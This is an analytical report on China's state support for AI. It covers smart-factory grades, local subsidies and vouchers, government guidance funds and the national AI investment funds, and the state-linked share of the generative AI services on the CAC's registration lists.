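The first buyer of a new machine faces a similar problem, bearing most of the risk that it will not work. China has support policies for the first unit of new equipment, the first batch of a new material and the first version of new software, and MIIT has told officials to use these policies for AI. In Shanghai, a project that uses AI to produce a first-of-its-kind machine tool or robot can receive up to 20 million yuan.

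If machines and agents exchange data using a common standard, a factory does not have to pay for a new connection each time it changes supplier. MIIT has its own technical committee on AI standards and also draws on groups under the Standardization Administration of China, the national standards agency. In March 2026 the ministry set up another committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI. American Affairs points out that standard-setting can leave smaller developers with months of paperwork.

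Most manufacturers will also need outside help to fit a model to their work, and MIIT has told industry bodies to publish lists of good specialist firms. Shanghai aims to develop five large providers by 2027. Haitu, in Changzhou, is the kind of company officials want. Its cameras and software monitor more than 1,000 mines for hazards, and it now sells similar monitoring to a local district. It does not build general models or computing centres. Changzhou also has a scheme for AI "night schools", similar to the evening lectures that Ding describes at British mechanics' institutes.

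### Four grades of smart factory

Officials use a national grading system, run by MIIT and five other central bodies, to decide which plants count as successes. Under MIIT's *关于开展2025年度智能工厂梯度培育行动的通知* (2025), firms rate themselves for the basic grade, and provinces or central state-owned enterprises certify the advanced grade. The excellence and leading grades are handled nationally. MIIT's criteria require every applicant to be above designated size, to have had no serious recent accidents, and to use key equipment and software that are "secure and controllable". Each grade also requires a minimum level on a five-level national scale of manufacturing maturity.

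| Grade | Maturity level | Minimum share of scenarios using AI | Performance required | January 2026 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | None | Above the provincial average for its industry | 35,000 | Over 56,000 |
| Advanced | 2 | None | Among the best in the province | Over 8,000 | Over 9,000 |
| Excellence | 3 | 20% | Among the best in China | Over 500 | Over 500 |
| Leading | 4 | 60% | Best in the world | 15 | 15 |

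The January counts come from the academy, and the later ones come from MIIT, as reported in Xinhua's *China deepens AI integration in manufacturing amid industry boom* (2026). Adding the grades together would probably count some plants twice, because a factory has to qualify as basic before it can become advanced.

A basic smart factory collects its main data in real time, automates key steps and runs its production and business records on software. It can do all this without AI. An advanced one shares data across departments and uses some intelligent systems, but the criteria set no minimum for these. Only the excellence and leading grades require a particular share of AI, so the 56,000 figure is better evidence of digitalisation than of AI use. Even the 20% rule is modest. The academy counted nearly 5,000 outstanding scenarios in just over 500 excellence factories, or about ten each, so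 an average factory would meet the rule by using AI in two of them.

The number of basic factories grew by about 60% in half a year, while the number of advanced ones grew by roughly an eighth. One would expect this pattern if firms can easily award themselves a grade, although many may have made real improvements or reported earlier ones late.

A factory needs official approval to be classed as an "advanced-level" smart factory, and the paperwork shows how closely each level of government follows the one above. The Fuzhou Municipal Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *关于组织开展2026年先进级智能工厂申报工作的通知* (2026) forwarded a call from Fujian province, which cited the six central bodies' plan. Firms rate their own maturity on a public website, then give their county office four bound paper copies of the application.

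Jiangsu wants its factories to use more AI than national standards require. By 2027 it wants about 5,000 advanced factories to use AI in over 20% of scenarios, the national minimum for the next grade up, and about 100 excellence factories to pass 50%. The province also publishes a table that firms use to rate their own use of AI, from entry level upwards. Officials consult these ratings when choosing factories for the higher grades, so firms that want promotion have a reason to overrate themselves.

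Chongqing's rules for a basic smart factory are more concrete. The Qianjiang District Government's *2026年重庆市基础级智能工厂（数字化车间）和先进级智能工厂条件* (2026) requires a project to cut operating costs by 15%, raise production efficiency by 10% and use energy 8% more efficiently. Renovated plants are measured against their own past performance, and new plants against the industry average. These results matter to factory owners, but the project must also cost at least 5 million yuan, or half that in some poorer counties. A project that achieved the same results for 2 million yuan would not qualify anywhere in the city.

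Some of the better factories do what MIIT's plan describes. Nanjing Steel built a digital model of its whole process, from the ore yard to the finished plate, and updates it with live data. The academy reports that energy use per process fell by 3% and quality costs by 10%. At SANY's construction machinery plant in Kunshan, also in Jiangsu, an AI system splits orders into thousands of steps and assigns them to production lines, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Neither example shows how many ordinary suppliers could afford such a system.

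In October 2026 MIIT's chief engineer, Wang Weiming, said the ministry was drafting a policy for "next-generation" smart manufacturing. According to China Daily's *Policy to spur next-gen smart plants* (2026), basic and advanced factories would strengthen their digital systems and apply AI from research to after-sales service, while excellence and leading factories, the top two grades, would try out new factory designs and production models. MIIT also wants industrial operating systems that link data, models, software and equipment. Shanghai had already released its own next-generation plan, with four major projects and 19 tasks. The city has 28 excellence factories and two leading ones, more than any other Chinese city.

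### Adoption for show, or useful experiment?

Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that this system can spread AI as quickly as Beijing wants. In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (2025), he argued that most AI Plus projects will stall for lack of long-term funding. Mobile payments already worked when China spread them in the 2010s, so companies mainly needed cash to find users, but AI needs months or years of development for each setting. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by nearly half in early 2025, and local governments were short of money. The Foreign Policy Research Institute also expects inland and second-tier cities to struggle to keep paying for vouchers, and the gap between Shanghai's caps and Changzhou's budget partly supports this concern.

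Another objection is that provinces duplicate each other's projects. In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained that local projects always seemed to involve AI, computing power or electric vehicles, and asked, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" In its manufacturing plan, MIIT warns against "rat race" competition, in which too many similar firms fight over the same market. Earlier rounds of local subsidies for steel, solar panels and batteries often produced competing firms, each backed by its local government.

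Competition between localities can also help officials learn which policies work. Singer describes a Chinese recipe in which Beijing signals what it wants, local governments and investors respond, and many projects fail while some succeed. Officials then copy what seems to work elsewhere, as they did with compute vouchers. Provinces can also find different roles without an order from Beijing. Guizhou, a poor southwestern province with cheap hydropower and a cool climate, became a hub for data centres. In August 2026 the Jiangsu Provincial Government told its localities to choose their own priorities based on their industries and resources.

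This defence depends on officials finding out which projects worked, and some do try. The Shenzhen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *打造人工智能先锋城市项目扶持计划操作规程* (2026) requires expert review, audits, site visits and an evaluation of results for AI subsidies, and Chongqing's savings thresholds measure an actual result. Shanghai's logs, by contrast, can prove that a firm used its chips but not that the work was worth doing. The spread of vouchers between cities is also weak evidence of success, because officials could see a rival city offering them long before anyone could measure what factories gained.

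The incentives to learn from failure are even weaker. When a city has promised a certain number of scenarios or smart factories, closing a poor project lowers its total. And if every larger firm in Wuxi must transform itself by the end of 2027, a firm there has little room to try AI, find it unprofitable and return to its old methods.

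## How does the state invest in AI and robot companies?

Local governments do not expect to get back the money they give out as vouchers and project subsidies. The Chinese state also buys shares in companies that make AI models, chips and robots, and officials hope to sell the shares later at a profit. Much of this investment goes through government guidance funds, which are state-sponsored and seek to attract other capital as well. These funds are the main tool of what Chen and Rithmire call the investor-state.

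### How a guidance fund works

Each fund starts with a public sponsor, usually a city, provincial or central government agency. The sponsor chooses which industries to back and commits some of the money, which comes from taxes and land sales. It then finds outside investors to supply the rest. Chinese officials call this outside money "social capital", but it often comes from state-owned enterprises and state-run banks, according to *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024).

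The investors form a limited partnership, in which one partner makes the decisions and the others mainly contribute money. Accounts differ on who decides. Beraja and colleagues describe a government agency as the deciding partner, with a veto over investments. In *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) describe sponsors who set priorities and leave daily management to professionals. Practice seems to vary between the two. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, who interviewed Chinese investors for *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, reports that some sponsors hire outside managers but still insist on approving every deal.

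Wuhan launched a 1 billion yuan fund for AI and humanoid robots in June 2026, according to the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 in *北京百亿级国资基金落地* (2026). The money came from the investment group Wuchuangtou, the Wuhan Fund and a Hubei provincial fund for humanoid robots. A subsidiary of Wuchuangtou manages the new fund.

Local sponsors usually want some of the money invested locally, so they add a local-reinvestment rule, known in Chinese as *fan tou*. In a hypothetical example, a city puts 200 million yuan into a fund and other investors add 800 million, making 1 billion in all. The city requires the manager to invest at least 1.5 times the city's share, or 300 million yuan, in local firms. The manager can invest the other 700 million anywhere in China.

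The city has then secured 100 million yuan more for local firms than it contributed, and it also owns a fifth of everything the fund buys elsewhere. The amount of private money it has attracted depends on who the other investors are. If state banks and state-owned enterprises supplied 600 million of the other 800 million, private investors put in only 200 million of the fund's 1 billion. The rule applies even when the city lacks good companies, so if local firms merit only 100 million yuan of investment, the manager still has to place another 200 million there. DiPippo and colleagues conclude that such rules often push money into weak local firms, and that poorer provinces lack enough viable technology companies to absorb it.

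The last step is the exit, when the fund sells its shares and pays its investors. It usually hopes to sell after the company lists on a stock exchange. Suppose the invented fund pays 50 million yuan for a tenth of a robot start-up, which lists five years later at a value of 2 billion yuan. If the start-up has issued no new shares in the meantime, the fund's stake is worth 200 million yuan.

Most start-ups never list, so Chinese investors protect themselves with a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy back the shares with interest if it misses a target. At 8% simple interest, the invented start-up would owe the fund 70 million yuan after five years. A company that has failed to list probably does not have that much to spare. According to Leia Wang, more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include such a clause, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is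 personally liable. Some investors have pursued founders' personal assets and had founders who could not pay put on a national blacklist of debtors.

These clauses make a share purchase close to a loan, which suits a company with steady sales better than one spending years on an unproven robot. DiPippo and colleagues put the typical life of a local fund at six or seven years, but many firms developing difficult hardware need 12 to 15. Local officials usually change posts every three to five years, so they prefer investments that will show progress before they leave.

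### How much money is there?

The HBS AI Institute's summary of Chen and Rithmire's paper reports more than 2,000 guidance funds. DiPippo and colleagues count over 2,100 by 2024, up from fewer than 100 ten years earlier. Estimates of the money vary much more, because sponsors announce a target, investors then promise part of it, and companies receive the money later, if at all. DiPippo and colleagues put total commitments above 13 trillion yuan by 2025, with roughly half of that invested.

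Leia Wang gives a lower figure of 7.7 trillion yuan committed to 2,178 funds by the end of 2024, including infrastructure funds. Without those, 2,023 funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan, about 62% of their 10.39 trillion yuan target. All of these totals include money for chips, batteries, medicines and much else besides AI.

Wency Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist* that state-affiliated investors supplied over 90% of the private-equity commitments tracked by the data provider Zerone in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. Part of the increase came from other investors leaving. Leia Wang notes that foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018 but only about 20% in 2023, as relations with the United States worsened. In 2024, venture fundraising fell to its lowest level in almost a decade. The state's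 share can therefore grow even if it invests no more money.

The state also invests through channels other than the guidance funds. DiPippo and colleagues trace its role as an investor to a Communist Party meeting in 2013, after which officials began to "manage capital" as well as enterprises. Two central holding companies, China Reform and China Chengtong, invest on the state's behalf, and their combined assets grew from about 248 billion yuan in 2016 to 1.58 trillion in 2025. State bodies also own "golden shares" in private internet companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. These are stakes of 1% or 2% that come with board seats or vetoes. Officials want them for control, since they are too small to matter much financially.

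### The national funds

Four national investors are especially active in AI and robotics. Most of the figures below come from *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计*, an October 2026 count by the newsletter 战投观察, reposted on the web portal Sina. The count is based on company registrations and press reports, so it will have missed some deals.

| Fund | Sponsor | Started | Announced size (yuan) | Known progress |
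|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Internet Investment Fund | CAC and Ministry of Finance | January 2017 | 100 billion | 30.1 billion paid in; 100 companies, at least 36 in AI |
| China Mobile's industry-chain fund | China Mobile | 2022 | 26 billion | 58 projects, about 43 in AI, quantum technology and robotics |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | MIIT and Ministry of Finance | January 2025 | 60.06 billion | About 16 AI deals; 5.4 billion disclosed |
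| National venture capital guidance fund | NDRC and Ministry of Finance | December 2025 | 100 billion, with a target of 1 trillion | Three regional funds set up; over 25 deals |

The National AI Industry Investment Fund is the only one of the four restricted to investing in AI. TMTPost (2025) reported that almost all of the fund's money, 60 billion yuan, came from its sole limited partner, the third phase of the state's chip fund, known as the Big Fund. That third phase had 344 billion yuan in registered capital, according to The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025), so adding the two funds together counts 60 billion yuan twice.

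Twenty-one months after the fund began, an MIIT official told reporters that it had backed a batch of good projects, but gave no names or amounts. The newsletter's total of 5.4 billion yuan is about 9% of the fund. The real figure is probably higher, because the newsletter doesn't give the fund's share of the funding round for Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. That round raised over $3.5 billion in all. Slow spending is normal for a fund with a 13-year life, but the 60 billion yuan is the amount the government has set aside for AI, not the amount companies have received.

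The fund paid about 980 million yuan for 0.28% of DeepSeek, the developer of some of China's best-known open-weight models. It agreed to pay 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of Kling AI, which generates video, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou's Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026). It also owns shares in the robot makers DEEP Robotics and Galbot. The best-known of these companies make general models or media software rather than tools for factories. In Ding's terms, backing them is closer to supporting champions in a leading sector than to spreading a technology, and it doesn't fit well with the idea that China has put frontier models second.

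The central government set up the fund to take long-term risks, and officials promoted it as "patient capital", money that can wait many years and bear losses. In the Kling agreement, however, the fund asked for and received redemption rights, the same protection as an ordinary investor, though it may not use them.

Other state investors have joined the same companies. China Daily reported that funds linked to the Beijing and Shanghai governments became shareholders in Moonshot AI in 2026, along with China Mobile. DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion from backers that included some of the country's most powerful state institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The national AI fund's 980 million yuan would be about 1% of that sum. In the largest rounds, state capital is usually at the centre and private Chinese investors join alongside it, according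 to Fortune (2026).

The China Internet Investment Fund led a 600 million yuan round in 2018 in the speech-recognition company Unisound, which listed in Hong Kong in 2025. The fund also invested in the robot maker Unitree in 2022, a year before MIIT published its guidelines on humanoid robots. Unitree's shares rose by as much as 629% on their first day of trading in August 2026. By October, 36 of the fund's 100 companies had listed, though not all of them work on AI. The CAC, one of the fund's sponsors, regulates some of the companies that the fund partly owns.

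China Mobile's fund comes closest to promoting diffusion because its owner, a state-owned telecom company, is also a customer. This gives a start-up a way into everyday use that money alone would not provide. For example, the fund invested in the quantum-computing firm Arclight Quantum, which was already supplying China Mobile's cloud business, and the two now develop products together.

### The trillion-yuan fund

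The largest of the four is the national venture capital guidance fund, which aims to attract 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. Writers often describe it as a 1 trillion yuan fund, as Gruzer (2026) does in the summary of *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan* before explaining that the figure is a target. The central government is providing 100 billion yuan and needs the other 900 billion to come from local governments, state enterprises, banks and private investors.

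The government announced the national venture capital guidance fund in March 2025 and launched it on 26 December. A national company invests in regional funds for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. These invest in smaller sub-funds, which choose most of the companies. Officials expect more than 600 sub-funds, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). At least 70% of the money must go to early-stage companies. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the fund favours firms worth less than 500 million yuan and limits each investment to 50 million. The separate national AI fund spent 28 times that limit on Kling shares.

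The NDRC official Bai Jingyu said that the fund would not require local reinvestment, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the local model. However, local governments may reintroduce the requirement in the layers below the fund, since they can still attach conditions to the money they add.

By July 2026 the three regional funds existed, each with more than 50 billion yuan, according to 每日经济新闻 in *京津冀基金与九只子基金达成合作意向* (2026). Leia Wang gives their registered capital as 30 to 47 billion yuan each. On either figure, the three together have well under a fifth of the trillion yuan. The fund for the Beijing region had just signed letters of intent with nine sub-fund managers, none of whom could invest its money yet. AI is only one of the fund's fields, which also include chips, quantum technology, biomedicine and aerospace.

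### What happened to the firms that got the money?

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, by Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, provides the best evidence on results. The four economists combined two commercial databases of Chinese venture deals with company registration records for 2000 to 2023. Because 82% of government funds' investments went into other funds, they traced the money through up to four layers to companies that make something, which let them link over 90% of it to particular firms. Their data cover 1,863 government funds, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies.

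Beraja and colleagues put the total for government funds at $912 billion over the decade to mid-2023, a yearly rate comparable to US spending on all its industrial policies. They describe this in one place as money invested and in another as the funds' total capital, so some of it may not have reached companies. AI-related firms received 23% of the government funds' investment, valued in the study at $184 billion, and 21% of private venture funds' investment. The researchers define AI firms broadly, by searching companies' registered descriptions for words such as "robotics", "automation" and "big data". This matched 1.4 million companies, of which 9,623 received government money.

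Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds are spread more evenly, so some inland AI firms have a government investor nearby but hardly any private ones. Government funds also chose weaker firms. Beraja and colleagues measured strength by the number of major AI software products a firm had made before investment, and privately backed firms had made about three times as many as government-backed ones. After investment, the government-backed firms grew faster, increasing their software output by around 500% by the end of 2023.

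The study found that government-backed firms increased their software output faster from a lower base, but privately backed firms still produced more in total. As a hypothetical example, if a government-backed firm goes from 2 products to 12 (500% growth) and a privately backed firm goes from 6 to 24 (300% growth), the privately backed firm still makes twice as many.

The government also tended to invest first. Of the 9,623 firms, 4,115 received both government and private investment. Among the 3,600 of these founded after 2010, government investment came first in about 71%. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares in the firm directly than when its money had come through another fund. The effect was stronger for firms with little software. Beraja and colleagues interpret this to mean that outsiders who can't easily judge a company treat government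 investment as a signal of its prospects or political support.

An investor might follow the government into a firm because the firm is promising, or because a firm with a state shareholder is more likely to win contracts and permits. The second reason wouldn't show that officials can pick good companies. The study can't tell the two apart, and it acknowledges that government connections or corruption may play a part. Government funds may also invest first partly because officials often tell them to invest early.

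The study also can't show whether the investments paid off. Beraja and colleagues compared firms of the same age, location, founding year and earlier software output, but the funds didn't choose firms at random. A fund manager may have noticed a talented founder or a promising order book that the data don't record, and that firm might have grown without the fund. Software counts are also a poor measure for a robot maker, and they don't measure profit, sales or whether any factory used the products. The databases over-represent prominent and successful deals, which probably makes the results look better than they are. Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the spending, and Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study, calls this "unclear".

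Leia Wang argues that state investment should not be judged by its financial returns. Between 2015 and 2019, about 500 electric-vehicle companies started in China with state support. About 400 later closed, but the survivors became strong enough, and their cars cheap enough, for BYD to overtake Tesla in 2025. She expects AI to follow a similar course. Embodied AI start-ups raised around 50 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, and more than 150 manufacturers entered the humanoid market within two years. Many will fail, but competition should lower prices for the factories that buy from the rest. The argument is plausible for products that already work and mainly need to become cheaper, as electric cars did, but weaker for humanoid robots, which still have to prove useful to most factories. The success of electric cars also does not show what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

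### Less money to give away

Some state support has already shrunk. DiPippo and colleagues added up the subsidies reported by 5,377 non-financial companies on China's stock markets. The total rose from about 80 billion yuan in 2013 to 240 billion in 2022, then fell by about a quarter to 182 billion in 2025. As a share of the companies' revenue, subsidies fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.29%. Tax breaks for the same companies fell from about 367 billion yuan in 2022 to 308 billion in 2025. Government procurement fell from 4.1% of GDP in 2016 to 2.5% in 2024.

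Local governments used to raise much of their money by selling land, and this money paid for many guidance funds. The property slump has cut that income. Local governments set up an average of 238 new funds a year from 2013 to 2018 but only 115 a year after that, partly because of stricter rules. By 2023, fewer than a third of funds had met their fundraising targets.

These figures do not mean that China is abandoning industrial policy. Listed companies produce only about 9% of China's value added, and their accounts don't include subsidies to buyers. Central funding for consumer trade-ins, which pay people to replace old goods, doubled to 300 billion yuan in 2025. For 2026 the government set aside 250 billion and added smartphones, tablets and products with AI to the scheme, which could help it reach its target for smart terminals. The state's science budget has held steady as a share of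 GDP. A few rich cities are still raising their support, as Shanghai did for factories in July 2026.

Equity investment appeals to a government short of cash because it might get the money back. In May 2025 Qiu Yong, a vice-minister of science and technology, described the change as a move from a "fiscal mindset" to a "financial mindset". Officials can also have state banks and enterprises invest, which keeps much of the cost off the public budget, but those banks and enterprises bear the losses if the companies they invest in fail.

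The study by Beraja and colleagues ends in 2023, so it mostly covers a period when local governments had more money than they do now and private investors were more willing to follow them. Later funds may not draw in private capital at the same rate.

In January 2025 the State Council told officials to judge a government investment fund on its whole record instead of a single loss, and to excuse managers who had done proper checks. A year later the NDRC and other agencies introduced lists of what funds may and may not invest in, along with annual evaluations that can lead to warning letters or lower management fees. DiPippo and colleagues think it is too early to know whether these changes are sending capital to better companies. A city that has lost its land income has a strong reason to enforce a redemption clause, even if the State Council has told it to be patient.

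## How much of China's AI services sector is tied to the state?

State-linked entities accounted for nearly 25% of the over 1,177 generative AI registrations that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had recorded by early 2026, according to the HBS AI Institute. These entities are government bodies, state-owned enterprises and firms in which either holds a significant stake. Chen and Rithmire studied the state's share using the CAC's public lists of generative AI services, which produce text, images, audio or video.

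### Which services are on the register?

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, such as a steelworks that uses a model to schedule its furnaces. Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. Regulators apply this phrase to most public chatbots and image generators.

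The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) keeps two lists, and English-language reports often call both "registration". Public services normally file with the national CAC. If an application only calls a model already on file, its developer registers with the local office instead. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest totals, up to 31 October 2026. Earlier totals come from China Daily, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

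| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | 407 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | 1,183 |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 481 | 1,277 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 2,200 |

Chen and Rithmire's count of 1,177 is very close to the combined total of the national and local lists at the end of 2025, so it almost certainly covers both. Their 25% figure therefore applies to a register little more than half as long as today's. Since February the local list has nearly doubled, while the national list has grown by 56%. Developers are adding applications built on existing models faster than services that need a national filing, as one would expect if the technology is spreading, although local officials may also have become stricter about registering older applications.

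### What do officials check?

Officials mainly check what a service might tell its users. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the process, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. A company usually starts by filing with an algorithm registry set up in 2022 for recommendation systems, which is largely a formality. For a public generative service, it then submits its own safety assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and gives provincial officials accounts to test the model. If they are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.

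A company cannot formally fail, but it can stay in this cycle for a long time. The CAC publishes only the successes, so the lists omit services that are still waiting or that developers abandoned. Scholars disagree about whether this is registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang emphasised that many firms only had to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment saw something closer to licensing because officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan's view for public chatbots.

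Since November 2025, a national standard has set a pass rate for the tests. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 types of risk and requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of them. The rate applies to the model's raw output, so filters can still catch some of the risky answers before a user sees them. The model must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, which stops a company from passing by having its model refuse anything sensitive. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and China Mobile helped draft the standard.

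### Who counts as state-linked?

The HBS AI Institute does not explain how Chen and Rithmire identified state-linked entities. The consultancy Trivium China set out its criteria for a similar count in *Seeking the next DeepSeek* (April 2025). It combined the generative AI records with the older algorithm registry, which gave 3,739 tools, and found state ties behind about 834 of them, or 22%.

Trivium included state-owned enterprises, companies under government agencies, state research institutes, companies that state universities had invested in and affiliates of state media. It also included any firm in which a state-owned company or state fund held even a small minority stake. The consultancy ran bulk searches of state databases and checked only a sample of the results, so it calls the 22% "a general figure, not a hard number". The Harvard researchers' figure is close, but they used a different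 list and possibly different criteria.

The treatment of minority stakes can change the result a great deal. Take an invented list of 100 services, each from a different company:

| State's stake in the company | Services |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | 12 |
| 10% to 50% | 10 |
| Above zero but under 10% | 15 |
| None | 63 |

The state-linked share of the list is 12% if only majority state ownership counts, 22% if stakes of 10% or more count, and 37% if any state shareholding counts.

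Moonshot AI and DeepSeek would both count as private under a majority-ownership rule, but as state-linked under a rule that counts any state stake. WireScreen's ownership study *Built and Owned* (2026) traced 18.1% of Moonshot AI's Chinese company to government bodies. It also found that DeepSeek's founder held 81.6% of that firm's Chinese company, which leaves at most 18.4% for all other shareholders, state and private. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes DeepSeek as partially state-owned. State investors bought into both companies after they had launched services, so the state-linked share of the register can rise even if no government body launches a service.

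A percentage threshold also misses golden shares, which can give officials more influence over a company than a passive 15% stake. Trivium classed ByteDance as private even though a state body holds a golden share there. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes state entities acquiring board seats as part of the 2020–2022 crackdown on technology companies, when regulators also fined Alibaba $2.8 billion.

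### Beijing, Shanghai and everywhere else

The companies on the register are concentrated in a few places. In Trivium's count, Beijing had 1,060 of the 3,739 tools and Shanghai had 616, together 45%. Adding Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu provinces brings the share to nearly 80%. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) claims that the city has 30% of nationally filed models and 35% of the two lists combined. TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services taking total to 211* (2026) gives the size of Shanghai's local registration list in early August 2026 as 211 services.

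These figures record where companies have their offices, but a chatbot from Beijing can have users in every province. Chen and Rithmire say the deployment of AI also remains concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai. In an interview with the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia, Chen said the overwhelming majority of AI firms and capital are in eight cities: Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen, Guangzhou, Suzhou, Wuxi and Hefei.

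The state plays a larger part where there are few private developers. State-linked entities registered three of Inner Mongolia's five tools and four of Jilin's seven. In Ningxia, a poor region in the northwest, a private company registered a chatbot that uses government data to answer questions about social security and housing funds. The chatbot counts as private under Trivium's criteria, though it provides a public service. With few private funds nearby, companies in some of these provinces may depend on officials for capital and orders.

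### What the 25% leaves out

Counting registrations gives an unused chatbot the same weight as one with 100 million users. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries in Trivium's data and DeepSeek had three, because a large group files separately for its shopping, logistics and office products. ABC Color's *China ya registra 1.245 servicios de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026) puts the number of generative AI users in China at more than 700 million, but the register doesn't show which services they use. Beijing's government reports 1.439 billion registered users for the city's leading models alone, which is about equal to China's population, so many of them must be second or third accounts.

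The register is also a poor guide to AI in industry. Trivium used DeepSeek's model to sort the tools by sector and checked 500 of the results. It found 1,114 tools for making or editing media and only 88 for industry, about 2% of the total. Seven were for logistics. The HBS AI Institute's summary, by contrast, argues that the state's presence keeps AI development aligned with industrial upgrading rather than consumer entertainment. Services offered to the public dominate the lists because the rules exempt internal use, so the state's share of them would reveal little about who is putting AI into factories.

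An entry shows who offers a service, but the underlying technology may belong to someone else. A private start-up can run its product on a state-owned company's cloud, and a state-owned enterprise can put its name on a model that private engineers mostly built. PetroChina's 70-billion-parameter Kunlun model supports geological research and office work, and state media reported that China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek helped develop it. State Grid, the electricity company, has a grid-management model called Guangming. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, State Grid said it would use DeepSeek's model to improve its own through distillation, or training one model on the output of another.

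### The state as buyer and supplier

These projects also show how the state buys AI. In February 2025 Premier Li Qiang urged state-owned enterprises to invest more in AI and experiment with generative tools, and Trivium found that several large groups responded. The consultancy concluded that most do little original development but pay for trials and provide places to test AI at scale. Government bodies mostly use generative AI for public-service chatbots, legal and policy research, and city management, including transport and policing. State media also use it to censor content. Trivium placed 115 tools in its government and legal category, which shows the range of uses but not how much officials spend on them.

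State enterprises tend to buy in their AI expertise, and the three state-owned telecom operators are the main exception. Trivium credited 41 tools to China Mobile, 38 to China Telecom and six to China Unicom. These add up to 85, but Trivium gave the total as 75, so at least one figure is wrong. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* counted only three models for China Mobile and five for China Telecom. The totals depend heavily on whether an analyst counts models or every tool built with them.

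China Mobile released Jiutian, the first general-purpose language model from a central state-owned enterprise, and built code generators, customer chatbots and voice systems on its own models. It is also one of China's largest cloud providers, so it may be a start-up's investor, supplier of computing power and competitor at the same time.

State research institutes are more ambitious. Trivium linked at least 30 tools to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates, including Zidong Taichu, a project to build a trillion-parameter model. One of these affiliates, a joint venture with the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily*, sells a model that checks text, video and audio for content to censor. Pengcheng Laboratory, another state institute, registered a general model with 200 billion parameters. But ChinaTalk judges that state-affiliated developers mostly build infrastructure and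 applications rather than compete for the strongest models.

### What face-recognition firms gained from the police

Government contracts can help an AI company in ways that its ownership records do not show. Before ChatGPT, face recognition was one of China's strongest AI industries, and local police were major customers. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, who also worked on the guidance-fund study, examined the effect of these contracts in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023).

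Face-recognition software improves with more images, and police agencies had far more video than most private firms could collect. A company that won a police contract could train its software on that video and use what it learned in products for shops or offices. But a contract also brings money and prestige, which might raise a firm's output even without new data. To separate these effects, the three economists compared contracts from agencies that could collect a lot of surveillance video with contracts from agencies that could collect little. Firms developed substantially more commercial software after winning the data-rich contracts.

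Agencies with many cameras may also be in richer cities with more commercial customers, so the result depends on how well the study separated the effects of cameras and city wealth. It still gives good reason to think that the state shaped a private industry simply by buying from it. The finding applies only partly to chatbots, because their developers can train on large amounts of public text. Government records may matter more for specialised services, such as those for medicine or law.

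### Customer or director?

Much of this evidence would also fit a state that is simply a very large customer, since governments everywhere buy software. State enterprises order systems from private firms because those firms have better engineers. Private developers also duplicate each other's work more than one would expect under central direction, in what ChinaTalk calls a free-for-all. In April 2025, 971 registered tools were billed as "large models", and many were probably adapted from a few well-known ones. Two years earlier, Robin Li, the head of Baidu, had complained that China needed a million applications, not 100 large models.

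State enterprises had political instructions to use AI, which supports the view that the state directs the sector. Their orders are therefore weaker evidence that a product is worth its price. Officials can also attach conditions to their purchases, and Zhipu AI's public-sector contracts came to depend on using Chinese chips. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of China and the United States, describes Chinese AI policy as an extension of decades of state-led digital planning, with investment flowing through state enterprises and other public bodies.

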